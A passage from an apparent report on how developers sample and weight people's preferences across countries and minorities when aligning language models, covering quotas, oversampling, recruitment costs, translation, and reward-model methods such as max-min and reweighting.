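Including minorities in a sample doesn't guarantee they will like the resulting model. Using the PRISM data, Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when some people choose a language model and everybody else has to use it. PRISM's participants had rated opening answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100, usually seeing four answers at a time. In each simulation, the researchers drew a group of Americans, found the model with the highest average rating in that group, and checked how well it suited the rest of the population.

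The researchers compared seven ways of drawing the group. Four drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the sample that matched the US census. The other three drew 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 or over. They repeated each draw many times and measured the results for four populations: all Americans in the sample, those who weren't men, those who weren't white, and those under 45.

The researchers measured people's satisfaction, which they call welfare, in two ways. The first was the average rating that members of a population gave the chosen model. The second was how often they rated its answer highest among those on their screen. The researchers counted one way of sampling people as better than another only if, for every level of satisfaction, it was at least as likely to exceed that level.

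Small groups more often chose a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 men also chose worse models for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white people chose models that the population rated higher on average than those chosen by representative groups, but their choices left non-white people worse off.

An invented example shows how this result could arise. Suppose 60% of a population is white. White people give model X an average of 70 and model Y 66, while everyone else gives X 50 and Y 55. The overall averages are 62.0 for X and 61.6 for Y. X leads by four points among white people, so an all-white group will usually choose it, but by only 0.4 points in the whole population, so a representative group will often choose Y by chance. The all-white group therefore picks the model with the higher overall average more reliably, but that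 model scores five points lower than Y among everyone else. Kirk and colleagues didn't test whether this explains their result, but the example shows how judging groups by the overall average can favor one that leaves out a minority.

No model was the favourite of a majority. The best model for the US sample by the second measure had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared beside three others chosen at random, compared with 25% for a model no better than the rest. That share could only fall if people compared the model with all 20 rivals. Even a perfectly representative sample can't remove this limit, because it comes from giving everyone the same model.

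The results were similar in the British sample and when the researchers filled in estimated ratings for models that a participant hadn't seen. But the balanced British and American samples total only 473 people, so the results for non-white Americans probably come from fewer than 100 people. Participants also chose their own topics. If white and non-white participants chose different ones, they may have preferred different models because some models handle certain topics better, and the experiment can't separate this from a difference in taste. The experiment is good evidence that a developer should check results for each group, but it can't show how much minorities would lose in a commercial model.

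### Quotas and oversampling

The simplest remedy is a quota. If a developer reserves two of 100 places for a 2% minority, the sample can't miss the group. But two people reveal little about what a group thinks, and the number of quotas grows quickly when a developer combines characteristics. Singapore's three ethnic and seven religious categories, divided by sex, would make 42 cells, so a sample of 500 would average about 12 people per cell.

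Deliberate oversampling gives a group more places than its share of the population. Suppose the developer has 500 participants in A and takes 100 of them from the 5% minority instead of 25. The minority's margin of error falls from almost 20 points to 9.8. To calculate the national average, the developer weights each minority answer by 0.25 and each majority answer by about 1.19. The weighting reduces the effective sample size from 500 to 438, which raises the national margin of error only from 4.4 points to 4.7.

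This trade-off is worthwhile for almost any developer who cares about the minority, and it works under every rule for dividing participants among countries. Without the weights, however, 5% of A's people would have 20% of the influence on the national result. Some developers may want this for a group that keeps losing, but they should choose it openly rather than create it by accident.

Oversampling helps most when a developer relies on a language model for part of the labelling. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) used synthetic data to compare uniform sampling of human annotators with a method that concentrates them where the model is least accurate. The second method was consistently more precise for the minority. The gain was largest when the minority was small, the budget for human labels was small, or the model made more errors about the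 minority. Uniform sampling was slightly better for the majority.

Finding the extra people can be difficult. Without a list of the group's members, a developer would have to contact about 2,000 randomly chosen residents of A to find 100 from a 5% minority, or about 10,000 for a 1% minority. Recruiting only in districts where the group is concentrated requires fewer contacts, but it leaves out members who live elsewhere, whose views may differ.

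### Missing figures and legal limits

Quotas and weights also require a reliable figure for the group's size. France's census doesn't ask about ethnicity or religion. India's 2011 census counted the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the state recognises as disadvantaged, but not the other castes. Lebanon hasn't held a full census since 1932, partly because the numbers would affect how religious communities share power.

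Researchers who study models run into the same gaps. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) predicts the opinions of detailed demographic groups and checks its predictions against real survey data, which it found for 79% of 917,876 groups. The rest were in 17 countries without public records of individual survey answers, so nobody could check the predictions there in the same way. In Meta's survey of 15,000 people, the national samples matched the population by race only in the United States, but Meta's Community Alignment dataset includes a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries.

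Even where figures exist, categories are hard to apply across countries. "Asian" means different things in Britain and the United States, and caste has no equivalent in most countries. PRISM asked people to describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into broader categories afterwards. This respects how people see themselves, but a developer can't use it to set quotas before recruitment. The most practical solution is to agree on a short list of categories with people in each country, also ask an open question, and accept that some categories won't be comparable between countries.

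The law can also restrict quotas based on ethnicity or religion. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bans the processing of data on ethnic origin or religion unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Developers can sometimes use language, region or a parent's country of birth instead, but each of these misclassifies some people. For example, a quota for people with foreign-born parents leaves out minorities whose families have lived in the country for centuries.

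### Risks to participants

A dataset that records people's religion, caste or sexuality alongside their opinions can endanger them. The risk is greatest for the smallest groups, which developers also have most reason to oversample. If a dataset contains a single 60-year-old woman from a religious minority in D, her neighbours may be able to recognise her without a name. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' identifiers, searched the conversations for personal details and forbade data users from trying to identify anyone, but acknowledge that privacy risks remain.

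A developer can reduce the risk by publishing broader categories or only group averages. This makes it harder for outsiders to check how the developer treated the minority, and averages for very small groups can still reveal individual answers. Where membership of a group is illegal or invites violence, a developer may do better not to ask about it and to accept a less complete sample. It shouldn't then present the sample as evidence of what that group wants.

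### Community bodies and who speaks for a group

Churches, caste associations, language societies and indigenous councils can reach people who don't join paid survey panels. They can also explain harms that outsiders overlook. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) notes that most annotators may miss coded insults that members of the targeted group recognise. Majority annotators can also see insults where there are none, and models trained to detect toxic language have disproportionately flagged the speech of African Americans.

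Measuring what a group's members prefer requires a random sample, although finding such harms does not. A religious organisation is likely to recommend people who attend its services and agree with its leaders, so the sample may leave out doubters and perhaps many women and young people. The 2021 Global Assembly had a similar problem when some local recruiters turned to friends and acquaintances.

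To recruit members of a minority, a developer can ask several rival organisations to invite people widely, then choose participants by lottery from everyone who responds. It should also recruit some members with no link to any organisation and compare their answers with the others'. If the answers differ, the people recruited through the organisations don't represent the whole minority, and a single average for the minority would hide this.

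Inclusion can also be a token gesture. A company may recruit a few people from a minority, mention them in its publicity and train the same model it would have trained without them. Kirk and colleagues call participation in their own field thin, because the people who supply feedback seldom share in the profits. A developer can make its commitment easier to check by deciding, before it collects data, which results for the minority would lead it to change the model, and later reporting whether it made the change.

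No list of groups will capture every disagreement. *Are we chasing ghosts?* tested theoretical ways of dividing annotators into groups and found some polarisation that no grouping, named or unnamed, could explain. Wightman and colleagues point out that people who share a minority view may have nothing in common that a standard questionnaire records. Quotas for known minorities can't guarantee such people a place in the sample, so a developer also needs to draw a large enough random sample within each country and record individual answers as well as group averages.

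## Languages, recruitment and cost

The four-country example assumed that a developer can recruit participants at random in every country at the same price. Real recruitment is much harder. *PLURAL* could not run its human evaluation in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few members there.

### Thin panels and English-only studies

Even very large countries can have few annotators on a recruitment platform. When Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built Re3Culture, a dataset on values in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, Prolific had only dozens of annotators in China and Singapore, and hundreds in Japan and South Korea (*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*). A world sample of 1,000 people divided in proportion to population needs 170 from China, more than a panel of a few dozen can supply. A developer who has to accept everyone on a panel also can't set quotas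 for age or region.

Yao and colleagues recruited more than 150 people in each country through local vendors, companies that recruit and manage paid annotators. Candidates qualified only if their nationality, ethnicity, length of residence, main language, family background and self-described identity together showed a lasting tie to the culture. The researchers selected people in batches and gave priority to groups that were still underrepresented, such as certain regions in China and ethnic groups in Singapore. The resulting sample is varied, but it includes only people who chose to take part and were at least somewhat familiar with language models. The researchers aimed to cover different groups and don't claim to match national populations exactly.

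English requirements narrow a sample further. PRISM and OpenAI's collective alignment project both required English, and in most countries people who read English comfortably are better educated than those who don't. Suppose 20% of a country's residents read English, and 70% of them want blunt answers, compared with 40% of everyone else. The national figure is 46%, but an English-only study will find about 70% whether it recruits 50 people or 5,000. Weighting the responses by education helps only if less educated people who read English have similar preferences to less educated people who don't.

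Studies that run only online have a similar problem. The Global Study of Everyday Norms, the 90-society survey that researchers used to test models' knowledge of norms, collected nearly all its data online. Interviewers questioned some participants in person in only two countries, Mauritius and Benin.

### What translation changes

A developer can drop the English requirement by translating the questions, but the translations may not mean quite the same thing. The everyday-norms survey used 41 translated questionnaires. Its main paper, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a set of nine moral dilemmas worked the same way in every society. One dilemma is whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin.

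The dilemmas had a similar overall structure everywhere, but in certain societies some drew higher or lower answers than people's other answers would predict. Translation is one possible cause. For example, a dilemma about "kin" changes if the translated word includes distant cousins rather than just parents and children. The researchers advise caution in comparing societies' scores.

Data-quality checks can also work differently in different places. One question in the survey told participants to tick both "very interested" and "extremely interested" to prove that they were reading. About 61% of participants passed this check and also promised to answer thoughtfully, but the pass rate varied widely between societies. Analysing only those who passed reduced the number of societies from 90 to 80, though the main findings held. A developer who removes everyone who fails such a check changes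 the allocation, probably in favour of people who are used to questionnaires.

Researchers left out some questions to comply with local ethics reviews. In Saudi Arabia, they didn't ask about kissing. In Kuwait, they didn't ask about kissing, flirting, violating a religious rule or breaking with a strong tradition. A country can therefore fill its quota of participants and still have no data on the subjects where it may differ most from other countries.

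### Multilingual projects compared

In 2024, the Canadian AI company Cohere published Aya, an early attempt to collect data in many languages at once. Roughly 3,000 volunteers wrote and edited questions and answers in 65 languages. The amount of data per language depended on who volunteered, so Arabic has 14,210 examples and Chinese only 4,909.

Most of Aya's content has little to do with culture. When Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) searched it for examples to use in their own dataset, *CARE*, they kept 27% of the Chinese examples, 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic. They discarded general questions such as how many hearts an octopus has. Cohere also published a smaller dataset on harm, for which speakers of eight languages wrote harmful requests and labelled each harm as global or local. The local label matters because annotators in one country may not recognise an insult that is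 obvious in another.

CARE contains 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and about 31,700 answers. A typical question is whether a gift of 40 yuan in a red envelope brings bad luck, because the Chinese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". To find customs that locals take for granted, Guo and colleagues asked students living abroad to search social media for stories of culture shock. Two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese then rated models' answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness.

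Training on these ratings raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on the Chinese questions from 3.78 to 4.88, but Mistral 7B's only from 3.53 to 3.61. The ratings also helped more than translated general-purpose preference data with 3 to 17 times as many examples. But the translated data weren't about culture, so the comparison can't show how much harm translation did.

A second group of native speakers agreed closely with the first. Close agreement among a few people is good evidence that an answer about chopsticks is right, but much weaker evidence of a country's opinions, because people with similar backgrounds may agree with one another while disagreeing with their compatriots. Two people also can't show how opinions differ among more than 20 Arab countries.

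The Collective Intelligence Project launched Samiksha in India in 2025 with Microsoft Research and the data company Karya. Samiksha covers one country in much more depth, with more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and more than 100,000 human evaluations. Workers from Karya's nationwide network write queries and judge models' answers as small paid tasks. The queries concern health, farming, education and law, and the workers judge accuracy, safety, usefulness, clarity and local relevance. These are mostly matters of knowledge, so the results are more useful for checking whether advice suits an Indian farmer than for learning what Indians value.

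Re3Culture asks about values more directly. Participants choose a realistic question that matters in their culture, rank the values that should guide the answer, and then write the answer themselves. Yao and colleagues designed it this way because people's ordinary preferences between answers reflect other qualities as well as values. They used a language model to classify the comments in which PRISM's participants explained why they preferred an answer in conversations about values or controversial topics. Helpfulness appeared in 55.7% of the comments, factual accuracy in 29.5% and agreement with values in only 11.4%.

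Values probably matter more than the 11.4% suggests, since a religious person may call a secular answer about grief "unhelpful" without mentioning religion. But a developer can recruit the planned number of people in every country and still learn mainly which answers those people found useful.

| Project | Coverage | People | Recruitment | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 65 languages | About 3,000 | Volunteers | Write and edit questions and answers |
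| CARE | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese | 9 main annotators | Native speakers who know the culture | Rate cultural appropriateness |
| Samiksha | 11 languages in India | Karya's workers | Paid small tasks | Judge accuracy, safety and local relevance |
| Re3Culture | 4 Asian countries | More than 700 | Local vendors | Rank values and write answers |
| Everyday-norms survey | 90 societies, 41 translations | 25,422 | Local researchers | Rate how appropriate behaviours are |

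### Who answered the everyday-norms survey

The everyday-norms survey reached far more countries than the other projects that recruited by country, because local researchers did the recruiting. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, an account by the survey's organisers, describes a network of nearly 150 researchers on six continents who collected data in their own societies in return for co-authorship and the right to use that data. The survey reached Benin and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, neither of which is in the joint European and World Values Survey data.

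The local researchers found participants through email, social media and survey companies, and compensated them with money, vouchers or course credit. By the planned deadline in February 2024, the organisers had data from 17,288 people in 71 societies for their main analysis. Later data and data from a few societies that had omitted questions raised the total to 25,422 people in 90 societies.

That is an average of 282 people per society, but each person rated only some of the 150 scenarios. Half of the national averages for single scenarios are based on 54 ratings or fewer, and some on just one. For a yes-or-no question, a random sample of 54 people would give a margin of error of 13 points.

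The participants did not resemble any country's adult population. Students made up 70% of the average national sample. In the pooled data, 55% of participants said they were students, but another 21.5% didn't give their status. Women made up 58% of participants and men 33%, and the mean age was about 27.

The researchers therefore compared their results with nationally representative surveys on topics that both covered. In their later study of language models, Eriksson and colleagues report correlations across societies of 0.73 for freedom-of-choice values, such as acceptance of divorce, 0.74 for views on gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. Each comparison covers 70 to 74 societies. In the smaller sample from the original deadline, the correlations were 0.72 for freedom-of-choice values and 0.81 for religious belief.

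These checks are good evidence for the survey's broad ranking of societies but weaker evidence for its national averages. If students in every country were 20 percentage points more accepting of divorce than their compatriots, the correlation could still be perfect. The checks also cover only three topics, none of which is an everyday norm such as whether people may laugh in a library.

Eriksson and colleagues also found that averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with averages for the full sample in 54 societies, partly because students make up most of the full sample. A better test, in the survey's main paper, compared students with non-students on the moral dilemmas and found a negligible difference. But non-students recruited by email or social media may resemble students more than other people in their country do.

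### Can a language stand in for a country?

A developer who can't recruit in every country might divide the sample by language instead. There are fewer major languages than countries, and a model can recognise the language of a question without knowing where the user lives. But people who share a language may differ in what they talk about and what they consider appropriate.

Web text provides some evidence of this. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of cultural topics on pages in the same language from different countries, using a distance that is 0 for identical mixes and at most 1. The distance was 0.079 between Egyptian and Moroccan pages in Arabic, 0.071 between Indian and American pages in English, and 0.047 between pages in Chinese from mainland China and Taiwan. To estimate the distance expected by chance, they repeatedly split pages from a single country into two random halves,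 which were less than 0.002 apart in 95% of cases.

For Arabic, the differences between countries are therefore about 40 times larger than chance would explain, but small on a scale that runs to nearly 1. They may also partly reflect which websites exist, since a third of the language-country pairs drew more than half their pages from one site. The country and topic labels are also rough. Countries can differ in topics without differing in values, since Egyptians could write more about football than Moroccans and hold the same views on marriage. The everyday-norms survey gives more direct evidence of differences in values, since Algerians and Saudis rated behaviours differently on the same Arabic questionnaire.

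Making a model better at a language doesn't reliably make it fit the speakers' values either. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine how several randomly chosen people would reply to a question on a topic such as abortion, without naming a country. They compared the share of imagined replies in favour with the share of survey respondents in favour, using the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

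Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched people's values better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, better language skills came with either no improvement or a worse match in three of the four languages. Across both families, how consistently a model answered repeated questions predicted its cultural fit better than its language skills did. The study covered only a few models from two companies, all now old, which isn't enough to establish a general rule. But it gives developers good reason to measure cultural fit separately from fluency.

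The language a developer asks in still matters. Guo and colleagues found that models answered questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture better in the local language than in English. People can judge tone and politeness only in a language they know well. The sensible approach is to set the number of people to ask by country, then offer enough languages in each country for all its residents to take part. In India's 2011 census, only about 44% of people gave Hindi as their mother tongue, so a questionnaire in Hindi alone would not suit most Indians. If a developer pooled all Arabic speakers into one stratum instead of dividing them by country, Egyptians would far outnumber Lebanese, and the sample could miss what is distinctive about Lebanon.

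### What a participant costs

Neyman allocation, in its basic form, assumes that participants cost the same everywhere. If they don't, a developer should compare how much precision each country adds per dollar. As before, w is a country's share of the world's population, S the standard deviation of its answers and n its number of participants. If a participant there costs c, the variance of the world average falls by about w²S²/(cn²) per dollar. The best division makes this the same everywhere, so

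n is proportional to w × S / √c.

A country where participants cost four times as much therefore gets half the sample it would otherwise get. Its total cost still doubles, because it has half as many participants at four times the price each.

The same division by √c applies when a developer cares equally about every country's estimate. Suppose a participant costs $20 in A, B and C but $80 in D, and the budget is $40,000.

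| Approach | A, B and C (each) | D | Margin in A, B and C | Margin in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number everywhere | 285 | 285 | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| Cost-adjusted | 400 | 200 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Same spending everywhere | 500 | 125 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

The cost-adjusted division minimises the sum of the four squared margins, but a developer who has promised every country the same precision can't use it. That developer has to recruit 285 people in each country, and all four countries bear part of the cost of D's higher price.

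Moderate price differences have little effect on the allocation. Re3Culture cost about $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including recruitment and management by the vendors. If the four countries would otherwise get equal samples, the formula would give South Korea 90 participants and Japan and Singapore 73 each for every 100 in China.

The formula leaves out fixed costs. A new country may require a translation, an ethics review and a vendor contract before anyone can take part. If these cost $5,000 and each participant costs $20, a sample of 50 costs $120 per person and a sample of 500 costs $30 per person. This weakens the case for sampling a few people from each of many countries. The everyday-norms survey avoided much of this expense because local researchers contributed their own work.

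### Pay and representation

Annotators' pay varies much more than the vendors' prices for Re3Culture. *PLURAL* paid its evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan $8 an hour. In *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset about how people discuss gender in YouTube comments, annotators earned about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya. Rates also depended on the annotator's level as a consultant, and the highest was about three times the lowest.

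Pay affects who takes part. An hourly rate of $8 is nearly twice what the Indian *GENDIS* annotators earned in a day, so it may attract graduates who would ignore a normal local rate. In Japan, the same $8 will mainly attract people willing to work for little. Paying local rates avoids this mismatch, but a Kenyan then earns less than an American for the same judgment. Neither policy is neutral, so a developer should at least publish what it paid in each country.

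Low pay also distorts the cost formula. Under the formula, the less a developer pays people in a country, the more of them it recruits, so underpaying them can make the sample look more inclusive. The developer should set fair pay first, then use the resulting cost in the formula.

Whether cost should reduce a people's share of the sample depends partly on why its members are expensive to recruit. Participants may cost more in Japan because wages are high, and in a remote region because few people are online and no vendor speaks their language. The formula reduces both groups' shares in the same way, even though existing data probably cover people in the remote region least.

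It is reasonable to consider cost when annotators provide evidence, since the developer wants to learn as much as possible for its money. But cost is a poor reason to give people less authority over a model. A resident of D has the same claim to a say whether recruiting them costs $20 or $80. Weights can restore D's share of the total, but not the precision lost from a smaller sample. A fair compromise is to set a minimum quota for each country regardless of cost and apply the formula only to the remaining places.

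### Their own view or their country's

A developer with few participants in a country can ask them what people there generally think, instead of asking for their own opinions. For *ScopeBench* (2026), informants from 49 countries described behaviour that people in their culture consider acceptable or unacceptable but that outsiders might not know about. *PLURAL* asked evaluators to pick the answer more typical of their country's values, because a representative sample is hard to get at that scale and a small group's own preferences may be far from the national average.

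This works well for widely known rules. If everyone in C knows that guests should bring a gift, ten people can report the rule about as well as a thousand. But people can share a mistaken belief about their compatriots, and asking more people won't correct it.

Asking people what is typical can also hide minority views. Suppose 65% of people in C think a model should encourage adults to obey their parents, and 35% disagree. If 100 people give their own views, the data will show a split of about 65 to 35. If the same people instead report what is typical in C, and all judge it correctly, the data will show 100 to 0. Nobody could tell from this data that about 35 of them disagree, and those people will have helped train a model against their own view.

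The question can even hide the majority's own view. If 60% of people privately accept divorce but most believe their neighbours condemn it, the data will show condemnation as the national view.

Yao and colleagues asked Re3Culture's participants for their own views and their impressions of their community's views, and told them to keep the two apart. The answers were similar but not the same. The researchers warn that people's impressions of their community may favour highly visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people want. When language models played members of the four cultures, their answers were nearly always closer to these impressions than to people's own views. A developer who asks only what is typical may therefore collect much of what models have already learned and miss the private opinions that models lack.

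Still, the typical view is sometimes the right one to collect. A visitor who asks a model whether to bring wine to dinner in D needs to know what hosts there expect, not what one annotator thinks of wine. In countries where the state punishes certain opinions, people can describe a norm without revealing whether they share it, although they may repeat the official line.

A developer should ask people what is typical when building a norm dataset, but ask for their own views when collecting preference data that will shape a model's advice or give people authority over it. Each record should state which question the person answered, because a developer who later mixes the two kinds of data will count reports about the majority as extra votes for the majority's view.

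## From the sample to the model: weights, training and scores

A developer can recruit the planned number of people in every country and still train a model that reflects a different mix of people. After collecting the responses, the developer decides how much each one counts, how training handles disagreement and how to average the test results. The candidate answers also matter, because people can choose only between the answers they are shown.

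### The same responses, opposite majorities

Suppose a developer asks 500 people in A and 500 in B whether a model should give blunt answers, and 200 people in A (40%) and 350 in B (70%) say yes. If both countries get the same total weight, the weighted share saying yes is 55%. If they are weighted by population, A counts ten times as much as B, and the share is (10 × 40 + 70)/11, or about 43%. The choice of weights therefore determines whether the result shows a majority for blunt answers.

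The 43% is an estimate of the share of the two countries' combined population that wants blunt answers. The 55% is the average of the two national figures, which a developer might use to give the two peoples an equal say, but it doesn't describe any population.

Survey researchers use design weights to correct for unequal chances of selection within a country, which population weights don't do. Carey gives the example of a survey that picks households and then interviews one adult in each. If their household is picked, someone who lives alone is certain to be interviewed, but someone who lives with two other adults has only a one-in-three chance, so their answer should count three times as much.

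Preference data add another complication, because some participants supply many more comparisons than others. If the participants in A make 10 comparisons each and those in B make 40, B supplies 80% of the data, and a plain count gives 64% for blunt answers. To give people their intended influence, the developer can weight each comparison by

W/(n × m),

where W is the country's intended share of the total, n is its number of participants and m is the number of comparisons that this person made. With population weights, a comparison from A then counts 40 times as much as one from B.

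Real datasets also differ in how many comparisons each annotator makes. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the median annotator made 67 comparisons in Meta's Community Alignment dataset and 19 in PRISM. If a developer merges the two and weights every comparison equally, a typical Community Alignment annotator has about 3.5 times the influence of a typical PRISM annotator.

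### Why a single reward model follows the larger group

A single reward model fits pooled comparisons best when it predicts the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives this result and tests it with simulated users. GPT-4 played people from two groups with different tastes, and the researchers varied the ratio between the groups in the training data.

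| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Accuracy here is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the user preferred. Even at 2 to 1, the model was no more accurate for the minority than guessing, which would be right half the time. Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurred between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1. In the four-country example, square-root allocation gives A about 3 participants for each of B's, instead of 10. If A's and B's tastes were as opposed as those of the simulated groups, this would improve a pooled reward model's accuracy for B by only a few points.

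The next stage of training can widen the gap. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, and the language model is equally likely to give either before training. The reward model will score the blunt answer about 0.41 higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, ideally, training makes an answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. With β = 1, the model gives the blunt answer 60% of the time. With β = 5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β = 10 it does so 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer tact almost never get it.

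Some information about disagreement can disappear even earlier. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects reduce several people's judgments to a majority vote before training. A vote of six to four then has the same effect as a vote of ten to zero.

With more than two candidate answers, the largest group's favourite doesn't always score highest. Under ideal conditions, the reward model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen rival, which gives the same ranking as a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule favours answers that most people find acceptable, so a compromise can score higher than an answer that a majority likes best.

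### Reweighting the comparisons

The simplest remedy is to multiply each comparison's term in the training loss by a weight, so that the minority's comparisons count for more. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PAFO* on two datasets in which a minority of users had unusual preferences. In one, DSP, three kinds of users made up 5% each. An ordinary reward model was right for 31% of the minority's comparisons. A model that also received information about each user was right for 69.7%. Reweighting raised this to 72.7%, while accuracy for the majority fell from 78.4% to 76.4%.

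In the other dataset, though, reweighting raised accuracy for both groups, from 70.3% to 73.3% for the minority and from 89.3% to 90.1% for the majority. Further training on minority data alone, a much stronger intervention, clearly hurt accuracy for the majority in both datasets. It raised the DSP model's accuracy to 82.7% for the minority but lowered it to 49.4% for the majority.

Zhao and colleagues' method avoids most of this trade-off. It trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains a single model on each person's comparisons to reproduce the gap between the scores that their group's model gives the two responses. On DSP this reached 74.5% for the minority and 78.7% for the majority. The final model doesn't need a user's group label, but it uses their identifier and past choices, which a developer won't have for a new user. The researchers also defined the groups by preference.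 Countries' preferences overlap much more, so both the trade-off and the gains from this method would probably be smaller.

As in a survey, heavy weights also magnify whatever is peculiar to the few people behind them.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A max-min rule trains the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In Chakraborty and colleagues' version, the developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The method starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats the assignment and retraining. The language model then trains, at each step, on scores from the reward model for whichever group it currently serves worst.

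On one pair of simulated groups, GPT-4 chose the max-min model's answers over the original model's 57.5% of the time when judging by the majority's taste and 60% when judging by the minority's. For a model trained with a single reward model on data with a 10 to 1 ratio of majority to minority, the figures were 55% and 45%. The test used only 50 prompts, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but the minority also did better under max-min on the two other pairs of groups.

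*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies a similar rule to survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method gives each country a weight and raises it when the model's error for that country is large. It lowered the largest error for any country and narrowed the gap between countries. Two countries received extra weight because the model's error for them was large from the start. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data.

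A balanced sample can still leave one group with a badly fitted model. In a simulation with two groups of equal size but different preferences, weighting by group size changed nothing because the weights were already equal, but the max-min rule reduced the error for the worse-fitted group. The survey experiment, however, treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so it protected countries but did not protect minorities within them.

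The main objection to max-min is that it can make everyone outside the worst-off group much worse off. Suppose 80% of people in A and 20% in D prefer blunt answers, and one model must treat all users alike. If it is always blunt, 80% of people in A and 20% in D get the answer they prefer. Under max-min, it is blunt half the time, and 50% in each country do. Compared with always being blunt, this means that on average 270 million fewer people in A and 300,000 more in D get the answer they prefer. Max-min can also give extra weight to bad data, because careless annotators are hard to predict and their group's error stays high whatever the model does.

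### Separate models for countries

If the model in this example knew where the user lived, it could be blunt in A and tactful in D, and 80% of people in each country would get the answer they prefer. A developer can do this with a separate reward model for each country, but most countries supply too few comparisons to train one from scratch.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, June 2026) adapts a general reward model with PRISM data from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The method mostly drops comparisons on which the general model already agrees with the country's annotators. The more strongly the general model disagrees with them on a remaining comparison, the less weight that comparison gets. If the general model scores the rejected answer d higher than the preferred one, the weight is e^(−d/β),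 where β is a setting. With β = 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.61 and a gap of 3 gives 0.05.

The table shows how often each reward model ranked two answers in the same order as the country's annotators. The last column gives the result for the best of the three variants that Oh and colleagues tried.

| | General model | Ordinary training on the country's data | Steerable method, best variant |
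|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant model, average of 7 countries | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| OpenAssistant model, Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 67.7% |
| Tülu 3 model, average of 7 countries | 62.6% | 62.9% | 63.0% |

The gain of "up to 7 points" in the paper's abstract is the result for Mexico. The average gain over ordinary training was 1.3 points for one model and 0.1 for the other. The test groups were also tiny. The researchers used countries with more than 20 participants and held back 15% of them for testing, so a country with 27 participants would have about four in the test.

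The method does save data, since it worked with a third to a half of the comparisons. Choosing those comparisons with the general model scored 3.5 points higher than choosing the same number at random.

A more revealing test used only the comparisons on which a country's annotators had disagreed with the general model. The tuned version of the method matched the annotators in 28.7% of these cases, and ordinary training matched them in 27.4%, so the "national" reward model still gave the general model's answer in most of them. Oh and colleagues consider a very high figure undesirable because a strong disagreement may be an annotator's mistake or an extreme view. This worry is reasonable, since PRISM's participants did sometimes contradict themselves. But the same weights also discount the strongest real differences, and a developer recruits people in Mexico to find those differences.

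All the data were in English, including the data from Chile and Mexico. Oh and colleagues also warn that treating a country as one unit can hide its minorities. In the example, a model that is always blunt in A still gives 180 million people there the answer they like less.

### Modelling the spread of views

Some methods try to preserve disagreement instead of choosing a side. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes reward models that learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. These models can distinguish an answer that half of people love and half hate from one that everyone finds mediocre. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents a method that infers which group sizes could have produced the comparisons and trains the model to serve the groups in proportion to those sizes. The method can recover only the proportions in the data, so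 if nine in ten comparisons come from A, the model will reflect that.

*Demographic Pluralism*, published by Amazon researchers in September 2026, estimates a country's spread of opinion without training on opinion data. For each survey question, a language model picks the relevant characteristics from a list that always includes age and gender and can also include education, religion and ethnicity. The method combines these characteristics into groups and removes implausible combinations. The language model then describes a typical member of each group and writes several perspectives its members might hold. A model predicts how someone with each perspective would answer, and the method averages the predictions within each group and then across groups.

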